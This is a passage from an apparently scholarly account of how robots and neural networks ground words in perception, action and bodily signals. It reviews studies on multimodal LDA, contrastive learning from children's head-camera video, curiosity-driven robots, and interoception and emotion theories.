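A robot that listens to people has no transcript, so the team also had the program find the words itself, using a more elaborate version of CELL's method. The program starts with ten candidate ways of cutting the speech into words. It sorts the objects once with each candidate's words, then gives more weight to candidates whose words are typical of the category the object falls into. Candidates with more weight are more likely to be kept for the next round, and the process repeats a hundred times. The resulting words gave an accuracy of 68% to 74%, depending on how much influence the researchers gave them.

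The best result came from ignoring the words at first and giving them more weight as the cutting improved. With the opposite schedule, which gave the words more weight early and less later, accuracy fell back to 56%, the same as without words. Results varied by seven or more percentage points from run to run, so the difference between 68% and 74% may be due to chance, but the fall to 56% is harder to explain that way.

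The objects also helped the program find words. When it had only the speech, it tended to split words into pieces, including *nuigurumi*, Japanese for "stuffed toy". When it also had the objects' features, it could keep *nuigurumi* whole. Its overall score for finding words rose only slightly, from 0.52 with speech alone to 0.58 with the features, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The improvement was mostly in words that describe objects, as one would expect if it came from the objects.

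The survey by Taniguchi and colleagues takes an earlier experiment by Araki's team as evidence that robots can form human-like categories without human language. In the 2022 experiment, however, the categories the robot formed from its senses alone only partly matched those the researchers used to score the result. Adding words closed much of the gap, but many of the words were more or less the names of the researchers' categories. A speaker who calls one object a toy and another a bottle has already done some of the sorting. The robot was also told to look for seven categories, the correct number.

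Other versions of the method need less help of this kind. *SERKET* (2017), a paper on building large models out of smaller ones, mentions an extension that estimates the number of categories from the data. Another extension arranges categories in a hierarchy, so that "plastic bottle" falls under "water container". A third gives some senses more weight than others when forming a category, so the robot forms concepts of properties, such as soft or green, as well as objects.

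### Joining objects to actions

A bottle is also something to drink from, but a single hidden category for objects cannot represent this use. *Integration of various concepts and grounding of word meanings* (Attamimi, Fadlil and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by stacking several copies of multimodal LDA in layers.

In *SERKET*'s arrangement, one copy at the bottom forms categories of objects from sight, sound and touch, and another forms categories of movement from the joint angles of a person the robot watches. A copy at the top takes these categories as its features, just as the lower copies take patches and noises. If objects in the bottle category often occur together with hand-to-mouth movements, the top copy can form a category that joins them, which an observer might call "drinking".

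When the robot sees a bottle, the lower layer assigns it to an object category, the top layer infers which joint category this suggests, and the robot uses that joint category to predict which movements are more likely. Attamimi and colleagues used the connections to generate sentences about what the robot observed. In *Integrated Cognitive Architecture for Robot Learning of Action and Language*, the lower layer also includes a concept of reward, and the whole structure feeds into a component that learns by trial and error what to do. Researchers have also built a model of emotion on the layered version, using inputs that include signals from inside the body.

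Stacking layers makes it easier to add new kinds of concept, but the designers decide which kinds there are. The robot can discover that bottles go with drinking, but it can't discover movements as a kind of concept, because the designers have already given them their own layer.

### Pulling pairs together and pushing others apart

Contrastive learning represents pictures and words in a single space, without using hidden categories, and adjusts their positions until each picture lies close to the words that go with it. OpenAI used this method to train CLIP, a well-known model, on 400 million captioned images from the web.

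The version for children's videos uses two neural networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, $v$. The other turns an utterance into a list of the same length, $u$, in the simplest case by averaging one list for each word. If the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, they form a matching pair. During training, the program takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and, for each frame, compares its own utterance with all the others in the batch. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

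$$L_{\text{frame}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

The product $v_i\cdot u_i$ measures how similar frame $i$ is to its own utterance. The exponential, exp, makes every score positive. The denominator adds up the scores of frame $i$ with all the utterances in the batch, including its own. The fraction is therefore the probability the model gives to the right utterance among all those in the batch. Its logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The minus sign turns this into a penalty, and the $1/N$ averages the penalty over the batch.

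The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and a frame has a similarity of 0.5 with its own utterance and 0.3 with the other. With a temperature of 1, the model gives the right utterance a probability of 0.55. Vong and Lake use 0.07, which raises the probability to about 0.95.

A second formula does the same for each utterance, comparing its own frame with the other frames. The final loss is the average of the two. After each batch, the program adjusts the networks slightly to lower the loss, which it can do by moving matching pairs closer together or mismatched pairs further apart.

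This is cross-situational learning in another form. The model can't learn from a single pair which part of the picture "ball" refers to, or which word in "look at the nice ball" matters. But "ball" repeatedly appears with frames that show balls, while "look" and "nice" appear with many different frames. Over thousands of pairs, the list of numbers for "ball" becomes more similar to the lists for frames that show balls.

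The same process can go wrong when two things regularly occur together. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, found that their model connected "hand" with sand because the child's family had mostly talked about hands while the child was playing in the sand. A person could have corrected this by holding up a hand indoors.

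### One child's recordings

Vong and colleagues' study was the first to show that contrastive learning could pick up words from a single child's experience. The child occasionally wore a head camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, which they estimate covers about 1% of the child's waking time, and 37,500 transcribed utterances from it. The vision network had learned only from this child's video, without labels.

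To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's own recordings, one of which showed what the word named. Over 22 categories, the model chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They then trained another copy on the same frames and utterances with the pairings shuffled. It scored 26.7%, so the original result depended on words and sights occurring together. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, scored only 66.7% on the same blurry, cluttered frames.

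The model did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background. It scored 34.7% over 64 categories and got more than half the answers right in only 16 of them. CLIP got nearly everything right, but it had learned from images of this type. The comparison with the first test isn't entirely fair, because some of the 64 words had come up only three times in the recordings. Still, much of what the model had learned about "ball" seems to have been specific to the balls in one family's home.

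The researchers also compared how the model arranged its words with how it arranged its pictures. If the pictures of cars lay closer to the pictures of roads than to those of balls, the word "car" tended to lie closer to "road" than to "ball". The correlation between the two arrangements was 0.37. This similarity of structure is between the model's own words and pictures, so it doesn't show whether a child would arrange them in the same way.

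### More children and stricter tests

A result from one child might reflect something unusual about that child's family, so Vong and Lake trained separate models on video from each of three children. They used about 500 hours of video in total and transcribed the speech with software instead of human transcribers. They then tested each model on new frames from the same child's video. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% over 41 categories.

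All three scores are well above chance, so the original finding was not a fluke. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suggest that the lowest score arose because that child's parents often talked to each other about things unrelated to what the camera recorded. More data of the same kind helped only a little. For the child from the 2024 study, about three and a half times as much data raised accuracy on the 22 categories to 63.2%. A more powerful language network didn't help, but the test used single words, so the network had no chance to make use of a sentence.

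In October 2026, Frank and colleagues used much more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children. If a young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, this is a little over seven months of waking life. A learner needs both to see well and to link words to what it sees. To separate these two abilities, they kept each vision network fixed and trained only the link. Some of the vision networks had learned from the children's videos, and others from 1.7 billion images, mostly from the internet.

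With the largest of the internet-trained vision networks, the model chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time for 60 common objects. With vision learned from the children's videos, it was far less accurate at every amount of data, though clearly above chance given enough. The weaker networks could tell the test photographs apart almost perfectly, but the model had trouble learning from cluttered scenes. The gap also appeared when the researchers tested the models on frames from children's videos, so it wasn't simply due to the internet networks being used to tidy photographs.

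So the mechanism in the earlier studies for linking words to sights works well, but only when something else has already supplied good vision. Children have good vision by the time they learn many words. They may inherit some of it, or learn it from more and better experience than a camera captures. So far nobody has produced comparable vision from head-camera video alone.

Frank and colleagues also tested which moments the model learned from. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial AI model, to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame. It labeled 10% of the pairs as matches, though a check against human judgments put the true figure at about 16%. A model trained on only that 10% reached 88.8% accuracy, higher than a model trained on all the pairs. Training without those pairs reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of other pairs, with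 similar length and nouns, improved it slightly.

A small share of what children hear therefore carries most of the information about the names of things. This fits Vong and Lake's explanation for the child whose parents talked over the child's head. It also helps explain why Frank and colleagues got similar results whether they took a given amount of video from a few children or from many. But children have to find the useful moments without a model like Gemini to pick them out. Toddlers can follow a speaker's gaze and attention, and those more sensitive to these cues tend to learn words faster. A model that could find the useful moments itself would learn more like a child.

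Some researchers try to help the model narrow down what a word might refer to. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) address the problem that the thing a parent names may be missing from the frame or lost among other things. Their program divides each frame into candidate objects, tracks each candidate through a short stretch of video around the utterance, and matches the utterance to the whole collection of candidates instead of to a single frame. This method builds in the assumption that words name objects that persist over time, which some psychologists also attribute to children.

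Most of these models go over their recordings many times in random order, while a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that takes in one child's experience as a continuous stream and learns from scratch to see and to link words to things at the same time. The paper reports that useful links can still form under these harder conditions.

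None of the models learns at the same pace as children. One-year-olds understand few of the words in Frank and colleagues' test, even though they have had more hours of experience than the models, but they improve very quickly during their second year. The models start to improve with little data and continue more gradually. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to convert amounts of data into ages. But the learning curves have very different shapes, and the researchers conclude that linking words to sights doesn't by itself produce the acceleration seen in children. Better memory and attention, or a growing sense of what other people mean, might produce it.

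The models' measures of similarity between nouns also correlated only loosely with adults' judgments of how related the nouns are. The correlation reached 0.31, while a simple program that used only which words occur near each other in the same speech reached 0.45. Vision still added information that the text-only program lacked.

### What did the designers supply?

Robots that use multimodal LDA and models trained with contrastive learning both connect words to nonverbal data, but they differ in how much of the connection their designers prepared.

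| What the learner needs | Multimodal LDA on robots | Contrastive learning from head cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Sight, sound and touch | Sight |
| Sensory features | Types chosen or prepared in advance | Learned by a network from unlabelled images |
| Number of categories | Fixed in the basic version, estimated in others | Not needed |
| Words | Ready-made for Araki and colleagues, found in speech by Taniguchi and colleagues (2022) | Ready-made, from transcripts |
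| Which things go together | Everything recorded from one object | A frame and the speech around it |

The table's row on which things go together is probably the most important. Araki's robot picks out one object, holds it and treats whatever a person says as a description of it, so, like CELL, it hardly faces Quine's problem. A contrastive model has only the timing of words and images to go on, and must find the ball somewhere in a messy kitchen. Its 61.6% or 51% is therefore more impressive in one respect than the robot's 87.5%, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

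Contrastive learning seems to have the advantage on features, since nobody had to decide that 500 types of image patch were the right number. But designers' ideas still shape a network that learns from unlabelled pictures. Vong and Lake, for instance, trained their model on randomly cropped frames and sometimes flipped them left to right. This teaches the network that a cup is the same cup when part of it is out of view or when its handle is on the other side. That is useful for recognising cups, but the flipping would make it harder to tell a left shoe from a right one.

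Supplying ready-made words simplifies the task more than it may seem. A transcript marks where each word begins and ends, and it shows a word in the same form whether a father whispers it or a grandmother shouts it. It also omits intonation, which might have helped. Araki's robot likewise starts with a vocabulary and enough grammar to extract nouns and adjectives from a sentence. Only CELL and the 2022 program had to find words in sound, and the 2022 program did so with one speaker talking clearly in a soundproofed room.

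All of these systems break Taddeo and Floridi's condition, as infants do, but Araki's robot breaks it most clearly. It runs many versions of its model at once and keeps those that best predict the words its users choose, so human categories influence the model through this selection as well as through the words. Giving a system a fixed number of categories is a more troubling kind of help, because no parent tells a child how many categories there are. The versions of multimodal LDA that estimate the number don't need this help.

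One clear advantage of multimodal LDA is that it can predict an unobserved property of an object, such as how hard a bottle will feel, with a probability for each possibility. The contrastive models can only score the pictures or words they are given. They are also trained without touch data. This may not matter much for a word like "ball", but "heavy", "sticky" and "push" get much of their meaning from what happens when someone handles an object.

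The head-camera models get some indirect benefit from action. The child who wore the camera turned towards interesting things, crawled to them and picked them up, and Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the model's success depends partly on those choices. Araki's robot picks things up itself, but its designers decided in advance that it would look, grasp and shake.

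## What does acting on the world add to the meaning of words?

A photograph of a hand against a box could show someone pushing the box, pulling it, stroking it or holding it still. The verb depends on what happens next, so a model that learns from single frames, such as Vong and Lake's, has little evidence for which verb applies. Video shows the movement but helps less with "heavy", because a full steel flask looks the same as an empty one until somebody picks it up. "Graspable" depends on the hand as well as the object. An adult can hold a grapefruit in one hand and a toddler can't, but a picture of the grapefruit doesn't show this difference.

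### What the cup will do

All these words concern what would happen if someone acted. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) makes this part of the definition of grounding. Roy, one of the two designers of CELL, starts from an agent's beliefs and derives the grounding of words from them. A robot's belief that a cup is on the table is grounded if it meets two conditions. The cup must have caused the belief, for instance by reflecting light into the robot's camera, and the belief must support predictions about what the robot will find if it acts on the cup.

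Suppose the robot is looking at a cup of coffee. It might predict that turning its camera to the left will shift the cup to the right in the image, that if it reaches out and closes its gripper, its touch sensors will respond when the fingers are eight centimetres apart, and that lifting the cup will take a certain force. "Graspable" then expresses the prediction about the gripper, and "heavy" would express a prediction of a large force. Similarly, when a customer says "this coffee is cold", the waiter learns what a sip would feel like. Roy adds that the customer probably also wants hot coffee, so a full account of meaning has to include speakers' goals.

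Harnad's filter only had to give the right answer when a cup appeared, but Roy's robot can also detect when it is wrong. If the cup turns out to be a picture on the tablecloth, the gripper closes on nothing. This partly answers Müller's complaint that Taddeo and Floridi's robot had no way to use a symbol wrongly. A failed grasp can reveal the mistake without a teacher's help, though a designer still has to decide what Roy's robot predicts and what it does when a prediction fails.

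Under Roy's conditions, if someone tells the robot about a cup in the next room, its belief about that cup is not directly grounded. Its belief about a cup it saw once and can never check again is not directly grounded either. Roy allows an agent to have many such beliefs, as long as it has others that it grounded without another agent's help.

*Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* describes accounts like this one as connecting an organism to its surroundings mainly through what it does, and calls them unsuccessful. One reason to doubt them is that prediction can be very simple. A cruise control may predict how fast a car will go when it opens the throttle, but few people would say it has a concept of speed. So being able to predict may be necessary for understanding "heavy" but not sufficient.

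Roy also did not address learning. Designers had built much of the structure of the robots' beliefs by hand, and statistical methods only set some of the numerical values. Other researchers have had robots learn the effects of their actions.

### The rolling one

In 2010, Davide Marocco and colleagues described a simulation in which iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, moved its arm into an object on a desk. The object was a ball that rolled away, a cube that slid, or a cylinder fixed to the desk. A neural network received the robot's bodily signals, a number for how round the object looked, and one of three labels. It learned to predict its next inputs, including the label. After training, it could predict the label from the other inputs as well as it did when given the label.

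In training, each shape had always behaved the same way, so the ball's label could have meant "ball" or "thing that rolls". To find out which, the researchers changed how the objects behaved. They freed the cylinder, which had been fixed in place during training, and when it rolled away the robot gave it the ball's label. When they turned the cylinder by 90 degrees so that it slid, the robot gave it the cube's label. When they fixed the cube to the desk, the robot gave it the cylinder's label. The objects' shapes had not changed, so the labels evidently meant something closer to "rolling", "sliding" and "fixed".

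Here a word clearly gets its meaning from the effects of an action. But the experiment's design favored touch over sight. The robot saw shape as a single number, which was nearly the same for the ball and the cube, while the three objects responded to its arm in very different ways. A robot with better vision might have learned "ball" instead.

### New actions from old ones

A robot that had to try out every action before learning its name would learn slowly. In *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, Cangelosi and Riga (2006) applied Harnad's zebra recipe to movement. They simulated two robots, each with two arms and a wheeled base. One performed and named actions that the researchers had programmed by hand, and the other learned by imitating it. At each moment, a program compared the two robots' joint angles and estimated the forces that would bring the imitator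 into the demonstrator's posture. The imitator's network then adjusted its connections to produce those forces when it received the action's name.

Once the imitator could perform the basic actions on command, people used the names of those actions to describe new ones, which the robot could then perform when it heard the new names. To make this easier, the researchers had given each group of joints its own part of the network, so that movements of different joints could combine without interfering. They considered this division necessary. Such movements add together, like "horse" and "stripes", but many actions don't. For example, people walk differently when they carry a full cup.

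"Use" is harder still, because the movement depends on the tool, such as cutting with a knife or painting with a brush. Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi (2016), in *Making sense of words*, trained an iCub on combinations of words, objects and movements. They linked "use" to tools, as in "use knife", and "make" to results, as in "make hole". The robot learned to carry out these commands by drawing on words and movements it had already connected, so both words got their meaning indirectly.

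In one test, when the command didn't match the object in view, the robot did what suited the object, which casts doubt on how much the words contributed. A person told to use the brush who could see only a knife would probably ask where the brush was. If the sight of a knife is enough to start the robot cutting, "use" may be little more than a signal to start. The evidence that a robot understands "use" would be more convincing if it could use a tool it had never encountered.

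### Moving the green block left

Cangelosi and Riga's robot needed somebody to describe each new action, but people can often perform a new action without a description. For example, anyone who has learned to move a red block left and to grasp a green block can also move the green block left. This ability to recombine known parts is one aspect of what linguists call compositionality. A group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan has studied how robots might develop it.

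In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues used a robot arm and blocks of five colours. They paired each colour with eight verb phrases ("grasp", "move" in four directions, and "put on" a green, blue or yellow block), which made 40 combinations. A hand-written program drove the arm through each combination ten times, with the blocks in different places, while the researchers recorded video and joint angles.

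Their neural network learns by predicting the images, the joint angles and the sentence that goes with them. It bases its predictions on a set of hidden numbers, $z$, and during training it minimises a quantity called free energy:

$$F=D_{\text{KL}}[q(z|X)\,\|\,p(z)]-E_{q}[\ln p(X|z)]$$

$X$ stands for everything the robot sees, feels and hears. The distribution $p(z)$ is the network's estimate of the hidden numbers before it takes $X$ into account, and $q(z|X)$ is its estimate afterward. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The rest of the formula measures how well the hidden numbers predict $X$, with a minus sign so that worse predictions raise the total. The network therefore has to predict $X$ well without moving $q(z|X)$ further from $p(z)$ than necessary.

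To tie words to movements, the researchers gave each sentence a code of ten numbers. The network must predict this code along with the images and joint angles, and training penalizes any error in the code. The same sentence can still go with many movements, depending on where the blocks are.

To plan from a command, the program keeps the network's connections fixed and adjusts the hidden numbers and the code over 50 rounds, until the network predicts a sentence that matches the command. The images and joint angles the network predicts alongside that sentence are the plan. The program can also produce a sentence from a recorded movement, by finding hidden numbers that account for the movement and reading off the sentence the network predicts.

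The researchers held back some of the combinations during training and tested the network on them afterwards. This is how often it gave the right sentence for a recorded movement:

| Vocabulary | Combinations in training | Trained combinations, new positions | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 colours, 8 verbs | 32 of 40 | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| 5 colours, 8 verbs | 16 of 40 | 70.0% | 51.7% |
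| 3 colours, 3 verbs | 7 of 9 | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| 3 colours, 3 verbs | 3 of 9 | 70.0% | 41.0% |

With the larger vocabulary and 32 combinations in training, the network named new combinations almost as well as familiar ones, though it still got more than a quarter of both wrong, possibly because the video was noisy. With the smaller vocabulary, the drop from familiar to new combinations was much larger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger vocabulary also came with over four times as many recordings. But the extra recordings hardly changed the scores for familiar combinations, so they didn't simply make the network better at everything.

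Planning followed a similar pattern. When plans for new combinations failed, they usually showed a sensible movement with the wrong colour or verb. The researchers compared the predicted images and joint angles with recordings of the real arm, but the arm never carried out any of the plans. Each plan took minutes to compute. The researchers also warn that a one-pixel error could put the gripper several centimetres off.

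The sentence codes hint at what the movements contributed. Codes for moving a block lay close together, as did codes for stacking, and codes for grasping lay between the two groups. This arrangement was much the same for every colour. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute it to similarities between the movements. The wording may explain part of the arrangement, since all the sentences about moving contain "move", but it doesn't explain why grasping lies between the other two.

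### A robot that chooses what to try

In that experiment a program chose every movement. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) instead let a simulated robot find out for itself what to do. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. The robot resembles a small crane truck, with two driven wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It receives commands such as "push left red pillar", made from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. Of the 180 possible commands, the researchers used 60 for training and kept 120 for testing.

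In each trial, the robot has 30 steps to carry out an instruction in an arena with two objects, and it earns a reward if it succeeds. A separate feedback voice names whatever the robot actually does. If the robot is told to push the red pillar but stops close to a green cone, the voice says "be near green cone".

The network again learns by minimising free energy, but the part that chooses movements has a different aim. It tries to maximise, over time,

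$$r+\eta D_{\text{KL}}[q(z|o)\,\|\,p(z)]+\alpha H$$

where $r$ is the reward for obeying the command, $o$ is what the robot has just observed, and $H$ measures how random its movements are. The constants $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set how much the other two terms count. The middle term is the curiosity bonus. It is the same quantity that the predicting part of the network tries to keep small, so the robot gains by seeking out experiences that change its expectations. As its predictions improve, those experiences earn it less, and it has a reason to try something else.

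Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots with the full curiosity bonus and ten with none. After 60,000 trials, the curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on, and the others at 41%. The incurious robots reached 80.8% after 120,000 trials, which is why OIST's announcement, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, describes robots that learn in half the time. Curiosity made learning faster, especially for pushing, but the robots could learn without it.

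Learning to predict may have mattered more. The researchers also tried a conventional learner that had no component for predicting its sensations. It scored close to zero with all six verbs, and about 59% when limited to three of the easier ones. The incurious robots had that component and eventually did well. The two systems also differed in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, but the result is what we would expect if Roy was right that prediction is central.

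Vocabulary size made a large difference again. With only 48 possible commands, a third of them in training, success on new commands fell below 30%. These robots had as many trials as the others, so lack of practice doesn't explain the drop, though it might have for the arm. Perhaps a robot that practises only 16 commands can learn each one separately, while one that practises 60 benefits more from finding what they have in common.

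### Childlike mistakes

Young children often say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually go back to "went". To see whether robots would do something similar, Tinker and colleagues swapped two commands. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar was rewarded for being near the green pole, and a robot told to be near the green pole was rewarded for watching the magenta pillar. Nine out of ten robots improved at these commands, got worse, and then improved again. Without the swap, none showed this dip. In one robot the researchers examined closely, the internal representation of the swapped "watch" command lay among the ordinary "watch" commands halfway through training and had moved to the "be near" commands by the end. Not every robot recovered fully, and final success at the swapped commands ranged from 5% to 90%.

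Since the 1980s, neural networks without bodies have produced the same dip when learning English past tenses, so the resemblance to children, though real, isn't evidence that acting matters.

OIST also reports that halfway through training the robots kept knocking objects over, though no command required it. Tinker compares this to play. The behavior is less surprising given that the robots earned a bonus for unexpected results, which a falling pillar can easily produce. Jun Tani, the study's senior author, cautions that the robots are not thinking like children.

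### Does the robot have to act?

Every robot in the curiosity study acted, so the study doesn't show whether acting itself helps. Curious robots also collect different data, because they try more things and the feedback voice describes more of what they do. From the researchers' description, this feedback could even include sentences held back as commands for testing. A robot might then have heard "be near red pillar" as a description many times before having to obey it as a command.

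A yoked comparison is the obvious way to separate the effect of acting from the effect of the data it produces. One robot explores by choosing its own actions, and a second receives a recording of everything the first saw, heard, felt and did. Both then take the same test.

We can almost predict the result for these robots, because acting can help them only through the data it produces. After each trial, the program stores a recording of it and trains the network on 32 recordings drawn from the most recent 256, so even the explorer learns from recordings. A partner that started with the same connections and received the same recordings would end up with the same network, apart from chance differences.

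The comparison would be more informative if the partner started with different connections from the explorer. The explorer looks for whatever changes its own expectations, and its partner may already predict those things well. If the partner learned more slowly, this would show that choosing one's own actions helps by fitting the data to gaps in one's knowledge.

Another partner could receive only the video and the words, with no touch, joint angles or motor commands. This would test whether the body's signals add anything to what an onlooker can see. This partner could be tested only on naming, since it would have had no practice at moving. It would probably do well with "push left", which is visible, and badly with "heavy".

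Existing experiments suggest that a robot doesn't need to choose its actions to learn words for them. A program determined all the movements of the arm in Okinawa, and Marocco's robot approached every object in much the same way. Children don't depend entirely on their own exploration either. *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds* points out that caregivers also provide experience of actions, and suggests that caregivers help infants notice the parts of those actions that matter for the language they are learning.

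### Seventeen words and two objects

The curious robot's vocabulary is 17 words, which always come in the same order. "Push left" counts as one word, so the robot never has to learn that "left" could go with another verb. The researchers also decided what each verb means. To "watch" an object, for instance, the robot must face it from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row.

A robot that ignored the word for shape could usually still find the right object, because with six colours and a randomly chosen second object, the two objects share a colour in only about one trial in six. It might also have time to try both objects, since going to the wrong one doesn't end the trial. A success rate of 85% therefore doesn't show that the robot used all three parts of the command. Scenes full of objects that differ from the target in only one respect would test this better.

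Tinker and colleagues hope that the experience a learner needs will grow with the sum of the numbers of words in each class rather than their product. For their robot, the sum is 17 and the product is 180, and the gap would be far larger for a child's vocabulary. Their results are encouraging, because training on a third of the commands was enough for the large vocabulary but far too little for the small one. But they always trained on a third, so the number of training commands grew with the product. To test the idea, they would have to enlarge the vocabulary while adding training commands only in proportion to the sum.

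None of these robots learned "heavy" or "graspable". The closest is the label Marocco's robot learned for objects that didn't move when it pushed them. A robot could learn "heavy" by lifting a few boxes that look identical but differ in weight. Since the robot couldn't tell the boxes apart by sight, the experiment would also show whether it had learned the word from lifting.

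## What do signals from inside the body add?

A robot can learn "heavy" by lifting boxes, but it can't learn "hungry" or "nervous" that way. People apply these words to themselves partly by sensing their own bodies, so a robot that learned them the same way would need internal signals comparable to those from a stomach or heart. It might manage without such signals if few words depend on them, or if there are other ways to learn those words.

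In *Interoception*, Connell, Lynott and Banks (2018) analysed ratings of 32,229 English words on six senses, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. Lynott's team published the full ratings a year later. Interoception was the highest-rated sense for 8.6% of the words, more than touch, taste and smell combined. "Adrenaline" and "jetlag" scored above 4 out of 5 for interoception and below 1 for every other sense.

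Interoception ranked highest for 13.6% of abstract words and only 3.0% of concrete words, even though abstract words are supposed to be the furthest from the senses. Emotion words account for part of this difference. Connell and colleagues matched 547 emotion words with 547 other words that were equally abstract and about as pleasant or unpleasant, pairing "angst" with "trickery", for example. The emotion words averaged 2.90 for interoception and the others 1.75. Interoception ranked highest for about 86% of the words related to fear or sadness, but only 40% of those related to anger.

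Asking people how much they experience a word inside their bodies may prompt them to make that link. Connell and colleagues therefore also used existing data on how quickly and accurately people recognise 19,041 words. Words with strong links to the senses were easier to recognise, and this advantage was clearer when interoception was included as a sense. So the ratings capture something that affects reading even when nobody mentions the body. It could still be knowledge about the body rather than a feeling in it, since interoception was the top-rated sense for "pancreas", an organ hardly anyone can feel.

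Later studies mostly agree about the ratings. In *Love, laugh, life* (2025), 52 people rated words on a five-point scale. Interoception ratings averaged 3.66 for words that name emotions, 2.71 for words that only call emotions to mind, and 1.87 for neutral abstract words. *Perceptual and Interoceptive Strength Norms for 270 French Words* reports that less concrete words again scored higher on interoception, though it ranked first for only six of the 270. In *The cross-linguistic comparison of perceptual strength norms for Korean, English and L2*, words that scored high on vision tended to score low on interoception in both languages.

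A test of whether people's sensitivity to their own bodies matters was less encouraging. In *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, Barca, Diana and colleagues (2026) gave 38 Italian women two seconds to decide whether they experienced a word through sensations inside the body or through the five senses. The women chose the five senses for only 17% of emotional abstract words, compared with 27% of philosophical ones such as "destiny". The researchers had predicted that women who were better at counting their own heartbeats would choose "internal" faster and more often for abstract words, especially emotional ones. But heartbeat counting was reliably related only to answers about concrete words. The study was small and heartbeat counting is a disputed measure, so this is weak evidence against a link.

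Language models provide a more direct test of whether someone needs a body to give these ratings. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same instructions as the human raters for 3,611 of the words. Its interoception ratings correlated with people's at 0.725, compared with 0.707 between two random groups of ten human raters. The comparison probably favors the model slightly, because an average over all the raters is less noisy than an average over ten. GPT-4o also gave higher ratings overall, averaging 1.92 against people's 1.07. Still, it ranked the words much as people do despite having no body, so identifying which words relate to bodily sensations doesn't require having felt anything.

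### Two skiers with pounding hearts

A beginner and an expert stand at the top of a steep ski slope with their hearts pounding. The beginner is afraid and the expert is excited, but according to the theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, their bodies may be in much the same state. The body supplies core affect, a general feeling that ranges from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and from calm to excited (arousal). The brain interprets this feeling using the situation and categories it has learned from experience. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* describes an emotion as "the brain's best guess". On this view, fear is a concept in much the same sense as "bottle" was for Araki's robot.

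Basic emotion theories hold that a small set of emotions evolved, each suited to a common threat or opportunity and each with its own expression and bodily response. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) reports that theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

The two theories imply different ways for a machine to learn the word "fear". If fear has its own bodily pattern, one of Harnad's filters could learn to detect it, and the word would name the filter's output. If Barrett is right, no filter on bodily signals alone could detect fear, and the machine would also have to learn from situations and from how people use the word.

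The classic evidence for basic emotions comes from faces. The psychologist Paul Ekman asked people in an isolated community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Americans identified these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* reports over a hundred replications of the finding that people recognise such expressions across cultures.

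Critics reply that the method made the task easy. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out that people in these studies usually matched still photographs of exaggerated, posed faces to a short list of emotion words or stories. Van Heijst and colleagues report that when participants instead sorted faces freely into piles, Americans' piles fitted the Western categories better than the piles made by people from remote societies.

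For a machine with bodily signals, evidence about bodies matters more than evidence about faces. The "fingerprints hypothesis", as *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls it, is the idea that each emotion has its own diagnostic bodily pattern. A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues did not confirm it, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, which adds that skin conductance mostly tracks arousal. Basic emotion theorists can reply that "anger" is too broad a category, because van Heijst and colleagues cite evidence that narrower kinds, such as anger in self-defence, have distinct patterns. The search for one brain region per emotion also failed, as *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* acknowledges, and researchers now look for patterns spread across the brain. They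 often train a program on brain scans already labelled with emotions such as "fear". *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* warns against treating the program's success as proof that the categories exist in nature, because the researchers chose both the labels and the most typical examples of each.

When people colour in an outline of a body to show where they feel each emotion, the maps differ between emotions and look similar in Eastern and Western cultures. In *Somatosensory and motor contributions to emotion representation*, Reddan, Chang and colleagues (2024) looked for matching patterns in the brains of 21 people, but their main result did not survive correction for the number of places searched. The maps could reflect shared concepts of emotion as much as shared sensations, since English speakers, for example, learn phrases like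 "a lump in the throat" along with the words for emotions.

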